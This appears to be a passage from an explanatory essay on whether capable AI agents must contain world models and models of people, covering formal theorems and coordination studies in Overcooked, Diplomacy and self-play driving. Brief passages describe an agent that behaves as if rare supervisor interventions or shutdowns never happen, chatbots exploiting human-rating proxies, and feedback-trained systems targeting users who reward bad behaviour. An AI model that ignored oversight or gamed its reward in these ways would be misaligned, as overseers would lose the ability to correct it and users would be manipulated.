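- The robot starts with a beep, and the gear then comes free at most *k* times in the ten trials.
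- The robot starts by flashing its light, and the gear then comes free more than *k* times.

Its first action commits it to one of these. After that it can only keep pulling the lever, so it needs to start with the signal that is more likely to turn out right. The number of successes *X* in *m* trials follows the binomial distribution,

*P*(*X* = *r*) = [*m*! / (*r*!(*m* − *r*)!)] *P*ʳ(1 − *P*)ᵐ⁻ʳ.

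If the lever works with probability 0.3, the chances over ten trials are:

| *k* | At most *k* successes | More than *k* successes | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Flash |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Flash |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Beep |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Beep |

The observer gives the robot the goal for each value of *k* in turn and records only its first action. A perfect robot switches from flashing to beeping at *k* = 3, so the observer estimates *P* as 3/10. The robot switches at the median number of successes, which is always close to *mP*, and more trials give a finer estimate.

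A robot with a δ of 0.1 has to switch at the same point. At *k* = 2, beeping would give it a 0.38 chance of success, which is less than 90% of the 0.62 it would get from flashing. At *k* = 3, flashing would give it 0.35, which is less than 90% of the 0.65 it would get from beeping. In other cases the two chances may be so close that the robot can pick the worse option and still reach 90% of the better one's chance, so a higher failure rate makes the estimate less precise. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and result, the observer can reconstruct the environment's transition function.

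This answers Brooks for goals of this type. The robot can't tell how many of the next ten pulls will work by looking at the gear, so its first action has to reflect information it already has. The result also goes further than older theorems that fit beliefs to behaviour, such as the statistician Leonard Savage's. Richens and colleagues note that those methods may assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, whereas theirs recovers the environment's true probabilities.

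### What the maintenance robot can ignore

Each trial in the procedure adds two sub-goals, and the opening signal adds one more, so 50 trials make a goal of depth 101. Suppose the maintenance robot has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to that depth, and that one step of its repair works half the time. The theorem limits the error in that probability to

√[ 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (100 × 0.9) ] ≈ 0.07,

so an observer could place it between about 0.43 and 0.57. The robot's policy must contain a fairly good estimate of how the repair goes.

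Now suppose that a supervisor steps in and stops the work with probability 0.01 at a given step. The limit is then

√[ 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / (100 × 0.9) ] ≈ 0.015.

This error is smaller in absolute terms but larger than the probability itself, so an estimate of zero would be within the allowed error. The theorem is therefore consistent with a robot that behaves as if the supervisor never stepped in.

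The either-or procedure leads to the same conclusion. The chance that the supervisor never intervenes in 50 trials is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so a well-informed robot should bet on no interventions. A robot that knew nothing about supervisors would make the same bet. With 75 trials, a depth of 151, the chance of no interventions falls to 0.47, and a robot with a δ of 0.1 has to bet on at least one. By the formula, the robot would need to handle goals of depth about 22,000 to guarantee an estimate within 0.001.

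Richens and colleagues conclude that, in general, imperfect agents need to learn only the more common transitions. Many of the human actions that matter most for safety, such as an inspection or a shutdown, may be rare in the agent's experience.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible results, with randomly generated probabilities. They let agents learn from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, and trained ten agents for each amount of experience. They then compared the probabilities that they recovered from the agents' choices with the true ones. The average errors included these:

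| Maximum goal depth in the test | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals extracted much more knowledge from the experienced agents but hardly any more from the inexperienced ones, because those agents had little more knowledge to extract. Increasing the depth beyond 50 made little difference even with the most experienced agents.

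All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's standard. The procedure still worked because they did well enough on average. This is encouraging because real systems are likely to have similar gaps.

However, the experiment doesn't test whether model-free agents form world models, because each agent built an explicit model from its exploration and planned with it. The recovery procedure used only the agents' choices, so the results show that it can find a model already known to exist. The claim that every sufficiently capable agent has a model depends on the proof.

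### Agents with immediate goals

Theorem 1 gives no useful limit for goals of depth 1, and Theorem 2 of Richens and colleagues shows that no other method could derive one from the agent's policy. Theorem 2 concerns an agent that pursues only immediate goals, in which a single action must lead straight to one of a set of target states. Even if the agent is perfect at all such goals, an observer can't use its policy to rule out any value from 0 to 1 for any transition probability.

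An agent with immediate goals only needs to know which action is best. Suppose that pulling a lever frees a gear 90% of the time and tapping the casing frees it 60% of the time. A robot that wants the gear free at the next step will pull the lever, and it would do the same if the figures were 20% and 10%. In their proof, Richens and colleagues use the extreme case where all actions have identical effects, so any choice is optimal.

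The agent's choices do reveal a ranking of actions, which is useful knowledge. A program that picks whichever headline will get the most clicks in the next minute may need nothing more. It may still learn a fuller model, since Theorem 2 shows only that it could manage without one. In reinforcement learning, the nearest equivalent is an agent with a discount factor of 0, which ignores everything after the next reward. Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue goals over months or years, so Theorem 2 does not show that those agents could manage without world models.

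### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and can see its environment completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent that chooses at random reveals less. Instead of a single first action, the observer has to look at how likely the agent is to beep or flash, and find the point at which beeping becomes the more likely of the two. For *m* trials, Cifuentes shows that the error is at most

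√[2*P*(1 − *P*)*L*/*m*] + 2*L*/(3*m*) + 1/*m*, where *L* = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

With 50 trials and a δ of 0.1, this comes to about 0.12 for an event of probability 0.5, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise. For the supervisor who steps in 1% of the time, it is nearly 0.05. The failure rate must also be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between beeping and flashing would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but we could learn nothing from its choices.

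Cifuentes proves that the same limit applies when states are hidden, even if the agent can't tell any two of them apart. This is possible because these goals have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will keep returning to the lever and pulling it, without knowing that it has done so. It needs knowledge only for its first decision, when it has to say which result is more likely.

Cifuentes points out that this depends heavily on how the goals are worded. The goals refer to the true states of the environment, which the agent never sees. If they referred to the agent's observations instead, an agent in a completely hidden world could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. We therefore can't conclude that an agent must model everything hidden from it, including people's mental states.

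The third improvement is to the goals. The either-or goals in the original proof combine every possible order of successes and failures, of which there are an enormous number. Cifuentes uses goals with only two alternatives, such as one success or *j* failures in a row. If the lever works with probability 0.3, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.34 and the chance of four is 0.24. A perfect agent would therefore prefer three failures to one success, but one success to four failures. These two choices alone show that *P* is between 0.276 and 0.318. For agents that don't randomise, this method's error shrinks in proportion to log *n*/*n*, faster than in the original theorem.

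### Knowing causes

A model can predict what will happen without including what causes what. Suppose a warning light comes on at the same instant that a machine stops. A maintenance robot can plan well if it knows how often the two occur together after each of its actions, even if it doesn't know whether the light stops the machine or a fault stops the machine and turns on the light. But if an engineer fits a bulb that never lights, a robot that assumes the light stops the machine will wrongly expect the machine to keep running.

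Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the researchers behind the 2025 theorem, published a related result about causal models in 2024. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. The 2025 theorem is about new goals in the same environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

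Both results are relevant to agents that learn from experience. An agent that always works in the same factory may only need to know which events tend to follow which. If its developers want to move it to another factory, or expect the factory to change, it needs to know what causes those events.

### Models with gaps

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, criticise the idea of a single failure rate that covers every goal. They consider an imperfect agent that chooses its actions from its goal and the current state, with no memory of earlier steps. They prove that for any failure rate below 1, the agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

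This affects one consequence of Theorem 1, that even a very unreliable agent must have an accurate world model if it can handle deep enough goals. Under the theorem's formula, an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on all goals up to depth 1,001 would reveal probabilities about as precisely as one with a failure rate of 0.1 up to depth 101. The proof by Lu and colleagues suggests that few imperfect agents could keep to such a rate as goals get deeper.

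Lu and colleagues challenge the idea that a general agent is about equally good at everything. They expect real agents to be good at some tasks and bad at others, and to have world models with matching gaps. This doesn't refute the theorem, which applies to any agent that meets the standard up to some particular depth. The original proof also uses only a small family of goals.

They therefore prove a more local result. If an agent does well on goals that depend on a single transition, then its policy reveals the probability of that transition, with an error of at most

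1/[2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δ*P*(1 − *P*)/(1 − 2δ),

provided that δ is below one half. In one comparison at depth 100, this limits the error to 0.67 percentage points, while the formula from Richens and colleagues allows 5.31. To find out which transitions qualify, though, an examiner needs to know their true probabilities in advance, or at least have good estimates.

Lu and colleagues also show that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, an observer can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be competent. For example, a robot that keeps pulling a useless lever looks sensible to anyone who assumes the lever works. The observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether the robot has a wrong model or is planning badly with a right one.

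Lu and colleagues demonstrated the gaps in an agent's model using a maze of 625 cells. They placed a key and a door at points where the model had passed their test, and the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at points where the model had failed, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck going in circles. An agent like this can be very capable as long as its model is accurate at the few steps on which success depends. Whether those steps involve people varies from job to job.

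### What the proofs leave open

All of these theorems assume an environment with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, in which the agent can always get back to where it was. They don't cover a robot that can damage a machine beyond repair. They also don't cover a workplace where people learn from the robot's behaviour and change their own, unless the description of each state includes everything those people have learned. Richens and colleagues think a more realistic environment would probably make it even harder to be competent without a good model, but they haven't proved it.

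The lack of deadlines is another simplification. If an agent can get from any state to any other and has unlimited time, it will eventually reach whatever state it is looking for. The maintenance robot would then always find an engineer and have no reason to risk the repair. The example only makes sense if the robot has limited time, which the formal definition of its goal leaves out.

More seriously, the proofs require competence at goals that amount to questions about probability. An agent that can reliably say whether a lever will work more than three times in ten must have some idea of how often it works. This makes the theorem less surprising, and its relevance depends on whether an agent that learns useful real-world skills also gains this ability. An agent that can follow a wide variety of instructions and compare plans with many steps probably has much of it, but an agent trained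 to do a single job may have very little. The health assistant's reward, for example, does not directly require it to pursue arbitrary goals on demand.

Premise 2 is therefore strong for the very general agents Silver and Sutton have in mind, at least for events that are common or matter to many of the agent's goals. For narrow agents, the premise is reasonable but unproven.

Even where the theorem applies, it is about what information an agent contains, not how the agent works. Suppose a printed table listed the best first action for every goal. An observer could recover all the transition probabilities from it by the same procedure, even though the table doesn't make predictions or use a model. The theorem shows that the agent has an implicit model, but Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't show that the agent uses this model to plan, or establish what the agent knows in any deeper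 sense.

The procedure can also miss much of what an agent has learned about its environment if the agent plans too badly for its choices to reflect that knowledge. Richens and colleagues suggest that examining a network's internal activity might reveal a model in such cases when questions about goals do not.

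## When predicting the environment means predicting people

The argument's third premise is that if an environment contains people, an agent can't predict how the environment will respond without predicting what the people will do. This is true of an agent that has to predict everything, but most agents don't have to. A lift controller can learn how long the doors usually stay open without knowing whether passengers are holding them for a friend or struggling with a suitcase. How much an agent needs to know about people depends on its goals, whether people learn from dealing with it, and whether it competes with them or has to cooperate.

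### People as part of the environment

Suppose a delivery robot rings a doorbell. The resident comes to the door with probability 0.7, and the door then opens nine times in ten, because the lock sometimes sticks. If the resident doesn't come, a neighbour lets the robot in one time in ten. The door therefore opens with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. In general, if *h* is a person's response to the robot's action *a* in state *s*, the probability of reaching state *s*′ is

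*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σₕ *P*(*h* | *s*, *a*) × *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *h*).

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues trained a cooking agent in an environment that included a simulated human cook. They treated the cook's choices as part of how the kitchen changes.

The factor *P*(*h* | *s*, *a*) is a prediction about people, but the robot doesn't need it if it knows the total. It could learn the figure 0.66 by ringing a few hundred doorbells, and it would use that figure the same way if the doors were automatic with faulty motors. A robot that knows only the total has at most an aggregate model.

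Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently general agent's policy reveals the probabilities of moving between states, but whoever describes the environment chooses what counts as a state. If "door open" is a single state, the agent needs only the probability that the door opens, 0.66. If "the resident opened" and "the neighbour opened" are different states, it needs their separate probabilities, 0.63 and 0.03. The agent needs to model individuals if the description includes who lives in each flat, and mental states if it includes what those people believe. Because the maintenance robot's goal is only to alert an engineer, it has to predict where engineers are likely to be, but not whether the engineer then gets up and mends the machine.

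### What an agent can leave out

Even if the description of an environment includes a lot about people, an agent may not need all of it. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term state abstraction for treating several states as one. A strict form merges states *s*₁ and *s*₂ only if every action brings the same expected reward in both, and the same chance of moving to each merged group of states *G*:

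*R*(*s*₁, *a*) = *R*(*s*₂, *a*) and Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*₁, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*₂, *a*), summing over all *s*′ in *G*.

Suppose residents answer the door 80% of the time if they are reading or watching television, and 10% of the time if they are asleep. A robot that earns a reward for each parcel it delivers can treat reading and watching television as the same state, but it has to distinguish them from sleep. If its developers add a penalty for interrupting people who are reading, the robot has to tell all three apart.

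A coarser form merges states whenever the same action is best in all of them. If the robot can only ring or do nothing, it should ring whether the resident is awake or asleep, so it can ignore sleep as well. If it could visit another house first, sleep would matter again.

An agent's model can also be wrong about people without harming its plans. A model is value-equivalent to the true environment if it gives the right value for each action, even if it is wrong about what will happen. More exactly, a model with rewards *r̂* and probabilities *P̂* has to satisfy

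*r̂*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P̂*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′)

for every state and action, and for every value function *v* in some chosen set. A value function gives the return that the agent can expect from each state onwards.

Suppose a fully open door is worth 10 to the robot, a door opened only as far as its chain allows is worth 5, and a closed door is worth 0. Residents open the door fully half the time and otherwise ignore the bell, so ringing is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, without discounting. A model in which every resident always opens the door on the chain gives the same value. That model describes residents very inaccurately, but a robot that used it would plan its deliveries just as well.

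The false model fails once the robot gets a second job, such as a doorstep survey, where a door opened on the chain is as good as one opened fully. The true value of ringing is still 5, but the model now gives it a value of 10. Each new goal adds a value function that the model must predict correctly. In an environment with *N* states and known rewards, *N* linearly independent value functions rule out all probabilities except the true ones.

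Premise 3 is therefore strong for an agent with many different goals, as long as people's behaviour affects whether it achieves them. An agent with one narrow goal may manage well enough by treating people as a source of unexplained variation in its results.

### People who learn from the agent

If a resident answers the robot's ring 80% of the time at first, but only 30% of the time after three wrong parcels, the robot has no single probability to learn. The theorems about world models assume that probabilities never change. Carroll and colleagues made a similar assumption when they trained agents with a simulated cook whose habits were fixed, but the real people in their study learned as they played. Some agents would only carry soup along one route, even if a person was in the way, and people learned to move.

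Counting human memory as part of the state can restore fixed probabilities. "No wrong parcels so far" and "three wrong parcels" are then different states, with fixed probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. An agent competent across goals in this larger environment has to know how people's reactions depend on what they remember. It therefore needs at least a model of individuals, since two neighbours may remember different things.

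Even then, the proofs don't strictly cover people with long memories, because residents can't go back to never having met the robot.

If the description leaves out memory, the agent's estimates will go out of date. If half of the residents have had three wrong parcels and half have had none, a robot that learns one average will give every resident a 55% chance of answering, which is wrong for both groups. A robot that keeps updating its estimate for each address will detect that a resident has stopped answering. But it won't foresee that a wrong parcel today will lead to failed deliveries next week, so it can't take those failures into account when it decides whether to check the label.

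### Competition and cooperation

The best-known successes of learning without human data, in games such as chess and Go, came from self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. These are two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain why an agent can play such games well against people without having met any. Sound self-play methods approach a minimax strategy, which does as well as possible against the opponent's best reply. It guarantees a score of

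max over π of min over σ of *u*(π, σ),

where π is the agent's strategy, σ is the opponent's and *u* is the agent's expected score. In a balanced game this is a draw on average. A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors equally often will break even against anyone. A model of the opponent can still be profitable, because playing paper against someone who favours rock wins more, but the agent doesn't need one to be safe.

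Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent expects its opponent to play perfectly and chooses a move that should bring it 3 points. The human makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7 instead. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same score, and the agent chooses the move that leads to 8 points if its partner plays perfectly. The human makes a mistake, and they both get 1, the worst possible result.

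Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor can pass each other if both keep left or both keep right. An agent that trains with copies of itself will settle on one side, but nothing in the reward indicates which side people use, so it may collide with them. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that even infinite computing power doesn't solve this problem. Their clearest example is language, since agents that invented their own would almost certainly not arrive at English.

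Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, add a reason that concerns training. In a zero-sum game, each improvement by one player gives the other a reason to look for a new reply, so both keep encountering new situations. Cooperating agents have no reason to try another convention once they have found one that works.

An agent passing people in a corridor only needs to know that people there keep left. This knowledge is a small aggregate model. The experiments with human partners test whether such knowledge is enough and whether an agent has to learn it from human data.

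### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built the standard test from the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and carry it on a plate to a serving counter. Both receive the same reward for each soup. They share a cramped kitchen, so they have to agree on who does what and who gives way.

In the 2019 study, one type of agent trained by self-play, another in a population of agents, and a third with a simulated partner that had learned to imitate human players from about eight recorded games per kitchen. Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people each play with one type of agent in five kitchens. The third type did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The self-play agents had rigid habits. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited for their partner to serve from it while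 the partner was filling the bottom one.

The simulated partner helped even though it was a crude aggregate model. But Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that training in varied enough situations might recover most of the lost performance without human data, and they suggested training one agent on many kitchens. Later studies have largely supported this.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a variety of partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play and saves three versions of each, from the beginning, middle and end of training. A new agent then learns to cooperate with all of them. The separately trained partners have different conventions, and the early versions stand in for unskilled players. In a study with 114 people, this agent delivered more soups than any other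 agent tested, including one trained with a model that imitates humans, and people preferred it as a partner. In tests with a simulated human, the agent's team made 10.6 deliveries per game, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained without the earlier versions of its partners.

This result weakens the case for human data more than the case for human models. The rival's imitation human was based on only a few recorded games per kitchen, so a better one might have reversed the result. The new agent also had to learn something about each partner during play in order to adjust to them.

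Training with varied artificial partners doesn't prepare an agent for everything people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes extra work for the same reward. Every self-play partner therefore learns to make onion soup. If a person dislikes onions and starts a tomato soup, an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play spoils it. Strouse and colleagues, who developed Fictitious Co-Play, had warned that it could produce poor partners if the reward didn't match how people approached the task. Here the agent would need to learn the tastes of the person it is working with.

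People don't all share one convention. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a study with 25 people and an agent trained on several deliberately different conventions. Ordinary self-play had found a convention that suited people in only half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered. The agent trained on several conventions scored higher with people than an expert human partner did.

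Many of the earlier agents turned out to be fragile. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that agents from the 2019 study, including those trained with an imitation human, often got stuck when a human player left plates on several counters. They stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, even in the simplest kitchen, where the agent could have made the soup alone.

Jha and colleagues took up the idea of training on many kitchens. They trained an agent on layouts from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ of them, with only a copy of itself as a partner. They then tested it with 80 people in two difficult kitchens it had not trained in. Compared with Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained in those same kitchens, it scored higher, collided with people less often and received better ratings from them. On 100 other new kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero.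 Jha and colleagues suggest that their agent had learned general norms, such as keeping out of a partner's way.

However, the highest-scoring method with people in that study was E3T, which trains a separate network to predict what the partner will do. E3T had the advantage of training in the test kitchens, and people found it less adaptable. Keeping out of the way works well with almost any partner, but it seems that predicting the partner can still lead to higher scores.

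Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent with a group of different partners across generated kitchens, and also had it predict the kitchen's next state. In November 2026 they reported tests in which 73 people played with this agent and five others, including those of Strouse and Jha but not E3T. It scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. Without the prediction task, the agent did clearly worse with other AI partners. Since the next state depends on what the partner does, the agent gained from learning to predict its partner, even though no human took part in its training.

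### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Only one can win, but players can hardly make progress without supporting one another's moves. In the version that Bakhtin and colleagues studied, players can't talk, so they have to infer one another's plans from their moves.

An earlier agent called DORA learned by self-play, without human data. It was better than any human in a two-player version of Diplomacy, as expected from the minimax argument. In the full game, it did well with copies of itself but poorly with other players.

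Bakhtin and colleagues built a new agent, Diplodocus, which also learns by self-play but with a penalty for departing too far from human play. They first trained a network τ to imitate recorded human games. During self-play, each simulated player then tries to maximise

*u*(π) − λ *D*(π ‖ τ),

where *u* is the expected score from strategy π, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If λ is large, the player stays close to typical human moves, while a player with a small λ mostly plays to win. Diplodocus assumes that the other players have a range of values for λ, and uses a small one for its own moves.

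In a tournament with 62 people, each of the 200 games had six humans and one AI agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so the average score is about 14%.

| Agent | Use of human data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for departing from human play | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker penalty | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | Trained against imitation humans | 23% ± 4 |
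| DORA | None | 13% ± 3 |

The margins are one standard error, so the order of the top three is uncertain, but DORA was clearly behind Diplodocus. DORA was still about average for the tournament, so an agent with no information about human habits can play passably.

Another agent first learned to imitate human players and then improved through ordinary self-play. Despite starting from human data, it became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. It also scored only 15% in a test against a mixed group of AI agents, compared with 13% for DORA and 29% for Diplodocus-Low.

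An aggregate model of players was enough to reach expert level in Diplomacy. Diplodocus used the same imitation network for all of its anonymous opponents and allowed only for differences in how closely they followed it. The result also shows that the rules of a game do not determine how people play it, so an agent needs another source for that knowledge. Recorded games are not the only option, because an agent that trained by playing against people could learn their conventions from experience. DORA did not have that opportunity, since it played against people only after its training.

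### Self-play driving

Driving mixes cooperation and competition, since drivers want to get to different places but all want to avoid a crash. In *Robust autonomy emerges from self-play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented GIGAFLOW, a system that learned to drive in simulated traffic made up of copies of itself, without human driving data. *SPACeR* (2025) cites it as evidence that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving, but warns that policies trained this way may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

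GIGAFLOW did have help from humans, because its developers built their knowledge of human driving into its reward. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, note that the developers tuned nine parts of the reward by hand to get natural, cautious driving. An agent rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road if its copies did the same.

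Repeating the result has proved difficult. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies that were trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and fell short of GIGAFLOW on two benchmarks, CARLA and Waymax. The policies got through intersections without collisions, but they ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Relying on cooperation is a natural mistake for policies trained only in traffic made up of their own copies.

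Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much difference human data makes. Their agents received a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They trained on 20 billion steps of self-play, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. Some had an additional penalty, similar to the one in Diplodocus, for departing from a network that imitated recorded driving. The researchers then placed each agent among recordings of real traffic:

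| Training | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Clean arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with 30 hours of human data | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation of 52 days of human data | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Agents that had never seen human driving arrived without incident almost as often as those with the penalty, and far more often than the agent trained by imitation. Human data made more difference to how they drove. Agents trained without it drove fast and squeezed through narrow gaps, and 23.3% of their at-fault collisions were severe enough to make serious injury much more likely, compared with 2.0% for agents with the penalty.

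Thirty minutes of data is about 200 clips of nine seconds each. An agent can't learn any individual's habits from so little, so the improvement must come from knowledge of how people drive in general. Some of that knowledge may consist of rules for the agent's own behaviour, such as how much space to leave, rather than predictions about others. As in the corridor, a driver who follows the local convention has less need to predict who will give way.

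The recorded vehicles in this test are a poor substitute for people because they follow their original paths whatever the agent does. A real driver's next move depends partly on the agent. *Argus* (2026) describes how this difference distorts the results. A cautious self-play policy was hit from behind in 147 test scenes because the recorded cars didn't slow down for it. After further training on recorded traffic, the number fell to 13, so much of the apparent improvement came from adapting to drivers who never react. Cornelisse and colleagues found that agents trained only among recordings caused collisions at a rate of 0.2–0.3% in recorded traffic, but 0.8–1.2% in traffic that could respond to them.

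### Looking for models of partners inside agents

An agent may work well with a partner because it predicts what the partner will do or because its habits suit almost anyone. To find out which, researchers train probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some fact, such as the partner's skill, from the internal activity of the agent's network. If a probe does better than chance on new examples, the activity contains information about that fact.

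In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) probed agents that played a version of Overcooked. The agents had memory but no component for modelling others, and they trained only on reward. Their artificial partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and each agent could tell its partner which job to do.

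The researchers recorded the agents' memory during games with 46 partners. At the start of a game, a probe of that memory predicted the partner's speed no better than chance. Its accuracy rose as the agent saw more of its partner. The agents also tended to give each partner the job that partner was faster at, so the agents seem to have used the information.

Some agents had trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't control what the partner did. Their memories contained much less information about the partner's speed, even less than those of agents that had trained with only one partner. This fits the coarser form of state abstraction, in which an agent merges states in which the best action is the same. A slow partner lowers the score, but an agent that can't reassign its partner has little reason to keep track of how slow the partner is.

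The finding also qualifies a suggestion by Richens and colleagues that the world model an agent needs for simple tasks could support social cognition, even if the agent learned those tasks alone. Their theorem is about agents that can pursue many goals, whereas the cooks had only one and learned about their partners mainly when they could use the knowledge.

In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through a game with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered, and the agent's memory came to resemble that of agents that had worked with the second kind of partner all along. This is close to swapping two people with different habits to test whether an agent models them individually. In a separate test, agents that could sense only their own square of the kitchen, and so couldn't see their partners, still averaged 9.43 soups per game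 with unfamiliar partners, against 5.8 for agents that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without a memory.

All of those partners were artificial, but the November 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues provides evidence about people. Their agent's predictions of the next state predicted its human partners' movements better than chance, and were more accurate for better players. A probe trained on games with AI partners to recognise a partner's skill gave estimates that loosely matched how much experience people said they had of Overcooked. The agent also acted on what it had learned about its partner, putting its onion in the nearest pot when its AI partner was well trained, and in the pot that would get at least one soup cooking when its partner was less trained.

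The same probe found no sign of partner skill in agents trained by Jha's method, which had done fairly well with people in the earlier study. An agent can apparently be a decent partner without a model of its partner's skill that the probe can detect. But the two types of agent differed both in the variety of their partners and in whether they had to predict the next state, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference produced the model. Zhang and colleagues also found that the model in their agents captured a partner's general level of skill rather than detailed intentions.

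An agent can track an individual partner's speed and skill without representing what the partner believes. Overcooked gives it little reason to represent beliefs, because both cooks in the standard game can see the whole kitchen, so neither can be mistaken about where the plates are. A kitchen divided by walls would allow a version of the Sally and Anne test, in which the agent moves the plates while its partner is out of sight and then has to predict where the partner will look. In real traffic, a pedestrian may not know that a car is coming, but the driving studies didn't test whether agents represent that lack of knowledge. None of the partners in these experiments could inspect the agent's work or switch it off, so the results provide no evidence about whether agents need to model their overseers.

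## Rewards that come from people

In *Overcooked*, a clumsy partner can reduce the number of soups an agent serves, but each soup earns the same reward whatever the partner thinks of it. In many of Silver and Sutton's proposals, a person produces the reward by buying something, sitting an exam or reporting a headache. The argument's fourth premise is that predicting people then directly helps even a narrow agent earn reward.

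The premise holds as long as the easiest way to raise the score depends on what people do or feel. Sometimes an agent can raise the score without involving the person, for example by shaking a step counter. Experiments show that training on user feedback can teach a system to pick out the few users who reward bad behaviour. But the clearest of these experiments used language models that had already learned about people from text.

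### Prejudged and grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton illustrate the difference between prejudged and grounded rewards using the example of a cake. An expert's rating of a proposed recipe is a prejudged reward, while a user's report of how the finished cake tasted is a grounded one.

The expert may mistake a good idea for a bad one, as commentators did with AlphaGo's move 37. The expert might give a chocolate cake with miso in it a low mark because it sounds horrible, even if most people would have enjoyed it.

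In a 2024 post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes a related complaint about training chatbots on human ratings. He argues that the ratings capture what looks good to people, which is only a proxy for solving the problem. Developers can't continue this kind of training for long, because the chatbot soon learns to produce answers that exploit the proxy.

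Both cake rewards come from people, however. With a grounded reward, the person responds to a result instead of a description. An agent trained on experts' marks earns more reward by learning which recipes sound good to experts. One trained on reports from people who ate the cake earns more by learning what they enjoy and what makes them say they enjoyed it. It might learn that guests praise a cake more if they are hungry when it arrives, or if the person who baked it is in the room.

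### How much of each signal comes from a person

Silver and Sutton list 23 quantities that could serve as rewards, from energy consumption to likes, and mention others in their examples. They don't sort them, but the signals differ in what a person contributes to the number:

| Type of signal | Examples | What a person contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Carbon dioxide levels, tensile strength | Nothing at the moment of measurement |
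| Bodily | Resting heart rate, sleep duration | A body's reactions, which the person only partly controls |
| Behavioural | Likes, visits, sales | A decision to click, come or buy |
| Institutional | Exam results, profit | Decisions by several people, under rules that people made |
| Reported | Satisfaction, pain, the taste of a cake | An experience, and a choice of how to describe it |

Tensile strength is the clearest case of a reward that doesn't come from people, because the load at which a metal bar breaks doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In Silver and Sutton's example, the measurement comes from a materials simulator.

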